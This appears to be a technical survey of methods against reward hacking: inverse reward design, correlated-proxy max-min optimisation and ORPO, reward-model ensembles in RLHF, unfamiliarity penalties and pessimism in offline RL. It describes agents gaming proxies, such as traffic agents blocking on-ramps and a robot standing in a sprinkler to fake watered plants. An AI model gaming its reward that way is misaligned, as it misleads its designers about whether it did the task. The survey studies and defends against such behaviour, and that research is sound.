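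In their model, a course of action has features φ, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features, w·φ. The designer has true weights w* in mind but writes down proxy weights. She picks a given proxy with probability proportional to

exp(β × w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average of the features that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy she could have written, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The agent has learned nothing about lava, and its beliefs about that weight stay at the prior.

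Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the distribution and plan for the worst case among them. Maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty about the weights, because with a weighted sum the expected reward is the reward at the average weights.

They tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, which the designer had not foreseen. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but could not reliably infer from the designer's reward how much weight to give it. Another version had two sensors that agreed about every kind of terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. This is close to the council's problem, since nobody can tell from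 the ordinary cases which sensor the reward should depend on.

In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. In one, the designer's reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, it came from a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered it less often than robots that took the proxy literally, and reliably avoided it in the simple versions. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which often labelled at least one lava cell as a target before the robot could be uncertain about it.

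Two planning choices made a large difference. The robot could take the worst weights for a whole route or separately for each step. Taking them separately is more cautious, because each step can be scored with a different set of weights, and it worked substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample rarely contains one set of weights that gives every dangerous terrain a low score. The robot also needed a zero point, for the same reason as the council. Assigning a value of zero to the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps usually had a route much like those in training.

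A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also miss unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model of the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously with the resulting distribution, including using the worst case per state or per route and comparing with baseline features.

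The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the chosen features can approximate the true reward and that the designer's errors are not systematic.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A correlation can define the set without a list of features or a prior. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so the main traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy.

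Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to the set of *all* rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. This set is infinite, but the worst case has an exact formula. The derivation uses the following symbols:

- U is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.
- V is a candidate for the true reward, rescaled in the same way.
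- L is how many times more often the new policy encounters a situation than the reference policy does.
- g is the average of U under the new policy, which is the proxy gain.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies encounter every situation equally often.

Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, but splitting V into two parts gives the same result. Every V in the set has the form

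V = rU + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with U. The correlation fixes the first part and leaves W otherwise free. The average of V under the new policy is therefore

r × g + √(1 − r²) × (the average of L × W under the reference policy).

The worst case is the W that makes the last average as low as possible. L − 1 also splits into two parts. One is g × U, which W cannot affect because it is uncorrelated with U. The other is the remainder, L − 1 − gU, whose variance is χ² − g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of L × W cannot be lower than −√(χ² − g²). It reaches that value when W is the remainder with its sign reversed, scaled to standard deviation 1. The worst-case reward is then

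rU − √(1 − r²) × (L − 1 − gU) / √(χ² − g²),

and the policy that does best in the worst case maximises

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The worst-case reward is lower for whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, beyond what the proxy score accounts for. Choosing for the worst case over this set is therefore the same as maximising the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Because g² is subtracted from χ², the penalty vanishes if the new policy departs from the reference exactly in proportion to the proxy score. The two terms are then equal, because the correlation already determines how much true reward such a change brings.

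For example, suppose a reference policy does A and B 49 percent of the time each and C 2 percent of the time, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2, and that r is 0.9. Always doing C has a proxy gain of 2.73, but its worst-case gain is −0.35, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Always doing B has a proxy gain of 0.87 and a worst-case gain of 0.56. B is therefore the maximin choice, though C has twice its proxy score.

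The penalty grows without limit as behaviour becomes rarer under the reference policy. If a new policy spends half its time on something the reference policy does in one situation in a thousand, √χ² is about 16. If the reference policy does it in one situation in a million, √χ² is about 500. If the reference policy never encounters a situation, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the set contains rewards that make the situation arbitrarily bad, and maximin rules out any policy that enters it.

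### ORPO and the exact worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues had already derived a similar penalty. They proved that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². Liu and colleagues' formula gives the exact minimum over the set, so it is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In the example above, the bound for B is 0.48 and the exact minimum is 0.56. But both formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, those with g greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². These are the policies certain to beat the reference, so the formulas can differ only in which of them they rank best.

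ORPO penalises differences between the situations a policy encounters and those the reference policy encounters, whereas the usual KL penalty for language models compares their actions. This matters when small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step had a small action penalty, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range.

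In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training on the diabetes proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward from the reference policy's −72,600 to −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions achieved −73,400, slightly below the reference, and ORPO achieved −47,600. For a language model, where the two kinds of penalty coincide, the chi-squared version scored 16.94 and the KL version 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a real developer could not do.

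### Five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO on five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had also used. Two were the traffic and diabetes tasks. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In the fourth, a robot in a grid world waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In the fifth, a language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion.

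| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

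The largest differences are in the worst-case columns, which show the quantity that max-min optimises. On true reward, ORPO was ahead in three tasks and max-min in two. Some of the worst-case improvement also came from better estimates of L. Both methods estimate L with a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's network more thoroughly, ORPO's true reward rose to −11.1 in the pandemic task and −48,300 in the diabetes task, almost the same as max-min's. In the tomato task, its worst case of −1.09 was better than max-min's.

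All the worst-case figures are negative, which is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues scale every reward in the set so that the reference policy averages zero, which makes its worst case exactly zero. By the method's own standard, the reference policy was therefore a better choice than any policy in the table, so training evidently did not find the maximin policy. The max-min policies beat the reference on true reward in all five tasks, but the theorem does not explain why, because its lower bound for them is below zero.

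Results also depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r in each of four tasks, and used the worst-case return to choose r. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the max-min policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. ORPO did worse than the reference in 21 of 36, sometimes by less than the noise, though it was tested over a narrow range of penalties. At r = 0.1, the max-min penalty should keep a policy very close to the reference, but in the traffic task true reward fell to −1,428.

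A fairer test of robustness used rewards that neither method had been trained on. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 rewards at each of several correlations and scored every policy on all of them. Max-min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, but the rewards came from the kind of set that max-min assumes.

### Far-fetched hypotheses

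Under maximin, a low score on any one hypothesis can rule out an option, however unlikely that hypothesis is. Suppose a council member proposes a fourth account of welfare, on which any change to the city is so disruptive that it leaves residents at 4 or below. Y and Z now have a lowest score of 4, so the council keeps the status quo, even if it thinks the new account has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

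One reply is to trim the set. If the council drops hypotheses with a total credence of 1 percent, the guarantee still holds with 99 percent probability, according to the council's own credences. Another is to keep the fourth account but cap its credence at 1 percent, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory allows. Y's lowest expected value is then 7.96 and the status quo's is 5, so the council picks Y again. Both replies bring back some of the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid. They are also risky, because a designer who had trimmed unlikely hypotheses might have dropped the one about lava.

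Liu and colleagues restrict the set in another way. The linear version of their method requires the true reward to have correlation r with the proxy and to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In the traffic task, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This requirement excludes rewards that score a policy low for arbitrary reasons, and the worst-case weights show which features the policy neglects.

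The restriction raised true reward from −750 with the full set to −675 in the traffic task, and from −11.0 to −9.9 in the pandemic task. The worst case within the linear set was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, so these policies beat the reference under every reward in the set. But when Liu and colleagues used the features of the true reward, including ones missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic task, by far the largest worst-case weight was on political cost, which the proxy had left out.

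### Who chooses the set

Critics can also object that the choice of hypotheses determines which plan the rule recommends. With income as its only hypothesis, the council picks X. With all three measures it picks Y, and with the fourth account added it keeps the status quo. If it instead adds an account on which Y is worth 0, X and the status quo are each worth 5, and Z is worth 9, it picks Z. The rule can recommend any of the four plans, so a council could choose its hypotheses to suit the plan it already wanted.

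Defenders can reply that averaging needs the same list, plus weights. They can also base the set on evidence instead of opinion. Inverse reward design derives it from the training environment, and the correlation approach derives it from a single number that people can estimate, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's situations, calculating its correlation with the proxy, and using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. With 100 situations and a sample correlation of 0.8, the standard 95 percent interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. The lower end is safer because too high a value may exclude the true reward from the set, while too low a value still gives a valid guarantee as long as the proxy gain is positive.

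They propose, as future work, combining maximin with regret for cases where r remains unknown. For each r, one calculates how far a policy's worst-case return falls short of the best worst-case return any policy could achieve, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Estimating r from ordinary cases is easier than estimating how a proxy behaves at the extremes, because the penalty already allows for the worst in cases that are rare under the reference policy. But the standard confidence interval assumes roughly normal data. A small sample can miss rare, large errors, as with the council's 50 ordinary plans, and the estimate of r is then usually too high.

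## Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Averaging ignores how far apart the scores are, and maximin ignores every score except the lowest. A chooser can instead take the average and subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. The *lower confidence bound* is

mean − k × standard deviation,

and the *variance penalty* is

mean − λ × variance.

These statistics describe the scores that the different proxies give to a single option. The chooser sets k or λ, and a higher value means more caution. If the city council treats its three measures as the whole population, the lower confidence bounds are:

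| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound at k = 1 | Bound at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, the status quo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| X | 12 | 12.75 | −0.75 | −13.51 |
| Y | 10 | 2.83 | 7.17 | 4.34 |
| Z | 7.33 | 0.47 | 6.86 | 6.39 |

The council picks X if k is below 0.20, Y if k is between 0.20 and 1.13, and Z if k is between 1.13 and 4.95. If k is larger, it keeps the status quo, the only plan on which the measures agree exactly. With the variance penalty, it chooses the plans in the same order as λ grows, switching at λ = 0.013, 0.34 and 10.5.

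The variance penalty depends on the size of the units, because variance is in squared points. If the council multiplies every score by ten, a given k has the same effect as before, but a given λ is ten times as strong. At λ = 0.25, Y beats Z by 8 to 7.28 on the original scale and loses by −100 to 67.8 on the new one.

The word "confidence" comes from statistics. If the true value has a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, it exceeds the bound with a probability of 84 percent at k = 1 and 98 percent at k = 2. Three rival accounts of welfare are not draws from a normal distribution, so the council cannot rely on these percentages. With three equally weighted scores, the bound is never above the lowest score when k is at least √2 (about 1.41). At k = 2 the rule is therefore more pessimistic than maximin. It gives X a value of −13.5, although every measure gives X at least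 2.

### When disagreement is good news

At k = 2 the council picks Z, even though Y scores at least as high on every measure. Y also drops below the status quo, despite scoring higher on all three measures.

The cause is Y's score of 14 for satisfaction. If that score were 8, like the other two, Y would have a mean of 8, no spread, and a bound of 8 for every k. Making residents less satisfied would improve the plan's rating. When three measures agree on a plan and one of them then rises, the bound falls if k is above 0.71. With five measures, the threshold is 0.5. Under averaging or maximin, raising a score never lowers a plan's rating.

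A council that picks Z makes a mistake if one of the three measures is exactly right, because Y is then certainly at least as good as Z. But if all three measures are imperfect, a satisfaction score far above the others could be a sign that Y is unlike the plans the analysts checked, and then the two scores of 8 would deserve less trust too. A penalty for spread makes sense only if disagreement is a reason to doubt all of a plan's scores.

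### An adversary who pays to be pessimistic

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive averaging, worst-case choice and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat an output's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can give equal weight to each model's score.

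An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q in order to lower the expected reward. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p, so moving far from p is expensive when β is large. The output's *effective reward* is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

min over Q of [ E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q‖p) ],

where E_Q(r) is the expected reward under Q.

To solve this, let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C, which shifts weight toward low rewards. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows that for every Q,

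E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q‖p) = β × KL(Q‖Q*) − β ln C.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore does best with Q*, and the effective reward is

−β ln E_p[ e^(−r/β) ].

For plan X at β = 2, the adversary puts 73 percent of the weight on health, 27 percent on satisfaction and almost none on income. This lowers X's expected score to 2.54. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.03 gives X an effective reward of 3.57. The effective reward is 8.76 for Y and 7.28 for Z, so the council picks Y.

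The three familiar rules are special cases:

- As β grows, the adversary can afford less and less change, so the effective reward approaches the mean.
- As β shrinks to zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score. With K equally weighted scores and a lowest score of m, it always lies between m and m + β ln K.
- If the reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The effective reward is then μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

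In the city example, the council picks X if β is above about 35 and Y if β is lower. It never picks Z, because the exact formula gives a plan a higher value whenever one of its scores rises. Y lost to Z because of a defect in the normal approximation.

That approximation is much worse for X. At β = 2 it gives −28.7, far below X's lowest score. Most of X's variance comes from one very high score, but a normal distribution is symmetric, so the formula assumes that equally large losses are just as likely. The next term of the series corrects for skewness, but adding it gives 31.3, above X's highest score. Hahami and colleagues show a similar failure for an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly while two flag it. For small β, the variance penalty puts the answer's combined score below the lowest of the ten individual scores.

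They also derive a mirror image of the formula, +β ln E_p[e^(r/β)], which *raises* the value of uncertain options. It comes from averaging, over the possible rewards, the weight e^(r/β) that an optimal policy gives to an output. At β = 2 it gives X a value of 27.8. The case for a penalty therefore rests on the suspicion that optimisation will find the outputs whose rewards are too high, not on uncertainty alone.

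### Calibration and small ensembles

The formula is only as good as the distribution p. The variance helps if it is large where the reward model is likely to be wrong, but reward models often aren't calibrated this way. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data that record only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who is 51 percent sure produces the same label as one who is 99 percent sure. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the raters' confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

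With a small ensemble of five models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent, and estimates of skewness are even less reliable. The exact formula doesn't require separate estimates of variance and skewness, but on a small sample it tends to give too high a value, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, though this is uncomfortable advice for anyone facing an option like X. For strongly heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest penalties based on the lower quantiles of the scores.

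The choice can even depend on how variance is defined. The council divided the sum of the squared distances by three. If it treats its measures as a sample and divides by two, as Hahami and colleagues do, the approximation at β = 2 gives Y a score of 7 and Z a score of 7.25, so the choice switches from Y to Z.

### Five small reward models and a large one

The paper on the unifying formula has no experiments. The rules it unifies come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), who say they were the first to use ensembles against reward hacking in language models.

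The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the true value, because asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on these labels. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a random 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

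Coste and colleagues trained the five reward models in each ensemble on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. They then optimised for the combined score using best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

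Under best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but showed no decline under the minimum or the variance penalty. The final differences between the rules were tiny, however. Answers chosen with the mean beat those chosen with a single model in 57.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 58.3 percent for the minimum and 58.2 percent for the variance penalty. Most of the gain therefore came from using five models rather than from the rule for combining them.

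The choice of rule mattered more under reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and reward models of 7 million parameters, the ensembles won 50.8 percent of comparisons when they used the mean, 57.9 percent with the minimum and 59.0 percent with the variance penalty. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, they won 56.2 percent with the mean and 63.1 percent with the variance penalty. The standard deviations were between three and four percentage points, so only the gap between the mean and the other rules is large enough to take seriously.

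Disagreement among the reward models during training helps to explain that gap. When the language model trained on the mean of noisy reward models, the variance between their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by about 20 percent. Training on the mean thus moved the language model toward answers that some reward models overrated, as one would expect if it was exploiting their individual errors.

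Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty on its own eliminated reward hacking under reinforcement learning. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance. The two kinds of penalty seem to complement each other, perhaps because the KL penalty keeps the language model near answers on which the ensemble's disagreement is still informative.

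Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's loss on ordinary held-out comparisons did not predict whether selection would exploit the model. In the best-of-n tests, reward hacking did not occur with the highest-loss model but did occur with some lower-loss models.

Hahami and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that the members of an ensemble can share failures, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Other researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with less computation than five separate networks need. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used ensembles whose members differ only in their final layers, and Dorka (2024) trained a single reward model to predict a distribution of rewards and optimised its lower quantiles.

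If β equals the KL coefficient of 0.01, as Hahami and colleagues propose for simplicity, the unifying formula gives a λ of 50. Coste and colleagues used only 0.5 in their main comparisons and found that most reasonable values worked well. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poor calibration.

### Unfamiliar answers

Disagreement and unfamiliarity are different warning signs. An option is unfamiliar when it is unlike the ordinary cases, whatever scores the proxies give it. The two often occur together, because the training data contain few examples similar to unfamiliar options and each model extrapolates differently. But reward models can disagree about an ordinary joke that divided the raters, and they can agree about a bizarre answer if they all extrapolate in the same way.

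A penalty for unfamiliarity needs only one proxy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt an existing technique for making agents explore. A network learns to predict some feature of each situation, and the agent gets a bonus where the prediction is poor, because a large error suggests the situation is new. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result "caution".

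Their predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer after the first ten layers. They train it on typical answers, which the language model wrote for questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They don't need correct solutions or human ratings for this training. When choosing among new answers, they subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the reward model's score.

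In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, wrote up to 512 answers per question. The true value was whether the chosen answer was correct. Besides GSM8K, Yu and colleagues used MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from other domains. In the table, the number before the slash is the highest accuracy at any n, and the number after it is the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

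| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Adding the penalty to the reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 81.1 percent at n = 512. But choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, achieved 80.3 percent.

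In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, and a short, correct solution to another problem 976th. With the penalty, the long solution fell to 996th and the short one rose to first. The long solution also lacked the final line the instructions required. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, and that the penalty filters out answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain may therefore come from formatting.

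On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 22.1 percent with the penalty alone and half that when the reward model's score was added. Yu and colleagues argue that on problems much harder than its training data, a reward model responds mainly to surface features that accompanied good answers in that data, such as length and a step-by-step layout. Selecting from 512 candidates then picks out the answers with the most of these features. If the reward model's errors had been independent of correctness, selecting by its score would have been no worse than picking an answer at random. The fall to 1.7 percent suggests that its errors favoured wrong answers. Yu and colleagues also capped these answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if the reward model scored longer answers higher, selection could have picked some that were cut off before reaching a conclusion.

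The penalty was also used outside its training domain, because the predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The penalty probably favoured answers that looked like complete, tidy solutions to school problems, which happened to help on these tasks. It would hurt on a task where the correct answers look unusual.

When the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the usual version. More accurate predictors also did slightly worse, because they could also reproduce the representations of unfamiliar answers. All these results come from one language model and, apart from a preliminary comparison, one reward model.

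Yu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified case. Answers have normally distributed features, and the reward model weights some features correctly and others arbitrarily. Without a penalty, best-of-n loses a fixed share of the best available value, however large n is. If the penalty measures how far an answer departs from zero on the unreliable features, the expected loss stays below a constant while the best available value grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so the share lost approaches zero. But the theorem assumes that the true reward does not depend on the unreliable features, so avoiding answers that are unfamiliar on those features loses little value.

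### Learning from a fixed record

The mathematical case for lower confidence bounds comes mostly from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a record of past decisions and cannot try anything new before it acts. An agent that can experiment has a reason to give uncertain options a bonus, because it learns from trying them, but an offline agent doesn't get this benefit.

Suppose a hospital has tried treatment A on 1,000 patients, and it succeeded 70 percent of the time. The hospital has also tried 50 other treatments on two patients each, and each of these actually has a 50 percent success rate. Each has a one-in-four chance of succeeding on both patients, so at least one almost certainly did. If the hospital picks the treatment with the highest observed success rate, it will switch to one of these and cure 50 percent of its patients instead of 70 percent.

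Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect *spurious correlation*, where an option unrelated to the best policy looks good by chance and misleads the learner. They distinguish it from *intrinsic uncertainty*, which arises when the record contains too little information about the best option. A suitable penalty removes the loss from spurious correlation, but no method can remove the loss from intrinsic uncertainty.

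The argument is short when there is only one decision to make. Let v(a) be the true value of option a and v̂(a) its estimate. Suppose that a penalty Γ(a) is at least as large as the estimation error for every option:

|v̂(a) − v(a)| ≤ Γ(a).

The chooser picks the option b with the highest lower bound, v̂(b) − Γ(b). Let a* be the best option. The true value of b is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of a*. That in turn is at least v(a*) − 2Γ(a*). So

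v(b) ≥ v(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the *best* option, however little the hospital knows about the bad ones. Without a penalty, the corresponding bound is Γ(a*) + Γ(b), which also depends on b, the option the chooser was misled into picking.

For the hospital, a standard statistical inequality gives a penalty of 0.06 for treatment A and 1.38 for each of the others. These penalties are valid for all 51 treatments at once with 95 percent confidence. Subtracting the penalty gives A a lower bound of 0.64. Even a treatment with a perfect record has a lower bound of −0.38, so the hospital stays with A.

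For sequences of decisions, Jin and colleagues use *pessimistic value iteration*, which works backward from the last step. At each step, the algorithm estimates the value of each action from its immediate reward and the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty. In a class of problems with a linear structure, its loss matches the theoretical minimum up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The data must come from the environment in which the agent will act, but they need not cover every possible action.

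*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value might be high. If one of the 50 treatments really cured 95 percent of patients, the hospital would almost certainly miss it. A better penalty can reduce this drawback somewhat. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) finds that penalties that allow for the largest variance possible within the range of outcomes are overly pessimistic compared with penalties that use the variance in the data, because actual outcomes usually vary less.

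These guarantees apply to proxies only if the penalty bounds the error. In the hospital's case it does, because each observed outcome is an unbiased sample of what the hospital cares about. The spread of an ensemble may not bound the error, because its members can share mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) considers an agent that never observes rewards and has to infer them from people's choices. This makes the penalty harder to construct, because errors in the inferred rewards affect planning, but the paper gives one for which the loss shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/2), where n is the amount of data.

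### Whether optimism does as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the claim that pessimism is optimal. They consider a single choice among several options, given a fixed number of past trials of each. Their rules rank an option by

average past result + α/√n,

where n is the number of trials. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, and α = 0 gives the *greedy* rule, which picks the highest average. A positive α gives an *optimistic* rule, which favours options with few trials.

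Xiao and colleagues judge each rule by its expected regret in the worst environment. They prove that every α within a certain range around zero achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. By this standard, pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are equally good.

The hospital example shows why. If the 50 little-tested treatments all succeed half the time, an optimistic hospital lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points by trying one of them. If they all succeed 95 percent of the time, a pessimistic hospital misses a 25-point improvement by staying with A. There is too little data to rule out either case, and the worst-case regret of any rule depends on the options with the least data. Comparing rules environment by environment does not establish which is best either, because Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that is optimal in one environment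 has arbitrarily larger regret than the best rule in some other environment.

They offer two replies on behalf of pessimism themselves. One is that its favourable cases are more common. A lower confidence bound does well if at least one good option has plenty of data, whereas an optimistic rule needs plenty of data on all the options worse than some good one. Suppose that m out of k options, picked at random, have unlimited data, and the rest have one trial each. The pessimistic rule then has a better regret guarantee than the optimistic one with a probability of at least

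1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

This is one half for two options, but 99.6 percent for ten options when five of them have plenty of data. The calculation compares upper bounds on regret, but in simulations with 100 options, each rule also performed best in the kind of environment the bounds implied. Real records may favour pessimism even more, because people usually try the options they expect to be good.

The other reply, from Xiao and colleagues, changes the standard by weighting regret by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option in each environment. A rule is then excused for missing an excellent treatment that the hospital has tried only twice, but not for abandoning a good treatment that it has tried on 1,000 patients. Pessimism is optimal by this criterion. As in Jin and colleagues' bound, the acceptable loss depends on the data about the best option. But someone who cares as much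 about undiscovered treatments as about known ones has no reason to accept the weighting.

The hospital may also want to be cautious because it cares more about avoiding a drop in its current success rate than about raising it. Regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss. If the hospital chooses by the lower confidence bound, it can be 95 percent confident that the treatment it picks succeeds at least 64 percent of the time. The optimistic rule gives no such assurance, because it may pick a treatment the hospital knows almost nothing about.

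## Choosing only where the proxies agree

A penalty trades off disagreement among the proxies against their average score. Under the lower confidence bound with k = 0.5, each extra point of income raises plan X's rating, so a high enough income score outweighs any loss of satisfaction and health. With a hard limit, the chooser first excludes the options on which the proxies seem untrustworthy, however high they score, and then picks the best of the rest.

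The city council could exclude plans whose scores vary too much across the measures, plans that don't score higher than the status quo on every measure, or plans that depart too far from familiar ones. To illustrate the last rule, suppose plan Z moves 4 percent of the city's budget, plan Y 15 percent and plan X 60 percent.

| Restriction | Plans that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest scores differ by at most 1 | S, Z | Z |
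| Every measure prefers the plan to the status quo | Y, Z | Y |
| The plan moves at most 10 percent of the budget | S, Z | Z |

The plans that pass a limit on spread form an *agreement region*. If one of the measures is right, and each plan's scores in the region differ by at most d, the council can maximise any of the measures there and lose at most 2d compared with the best plan in the region. The chosen plan's score may be up to d too high, and the best plan's score up to d too low. With d = 1, the council can lose at most two points.

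This guarantee does not cover options outside the region, including Y, which no measure ranks below Z. If satisfaction is the true value, the council gives up seven points of it and gains nothing in return. The choice of d also decides the outcome, because a limit of 6 admits Y and a limit of 28 admits X. Like an ensemble's variance, the spread requires the measures to share a unit and zero point.

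A limit on distance does not use the scores, so it would exclude a large rebuilding programme that scores highly on all three measures and admit a small tax change on which the measures disagree sharply.

### Unanimity and the status quo

The unanimity rule comes from economics. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) drops the axiom that a rational person can rank any two options. The chooser has a set of probability distributions and prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected value under every distribution. Bewley also assumes that people never pick an option when they prefer another available one, and that they leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. He calls the second assumption *inertia*.

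Suppose the council's distributions are all those that give each of the three value hypotheses a credence above zero. The council then prefers Y to both Z and S. It cannot rank X against any other plan, because X is best for income and worst for health. Inertia rules out X, which leaves Y.

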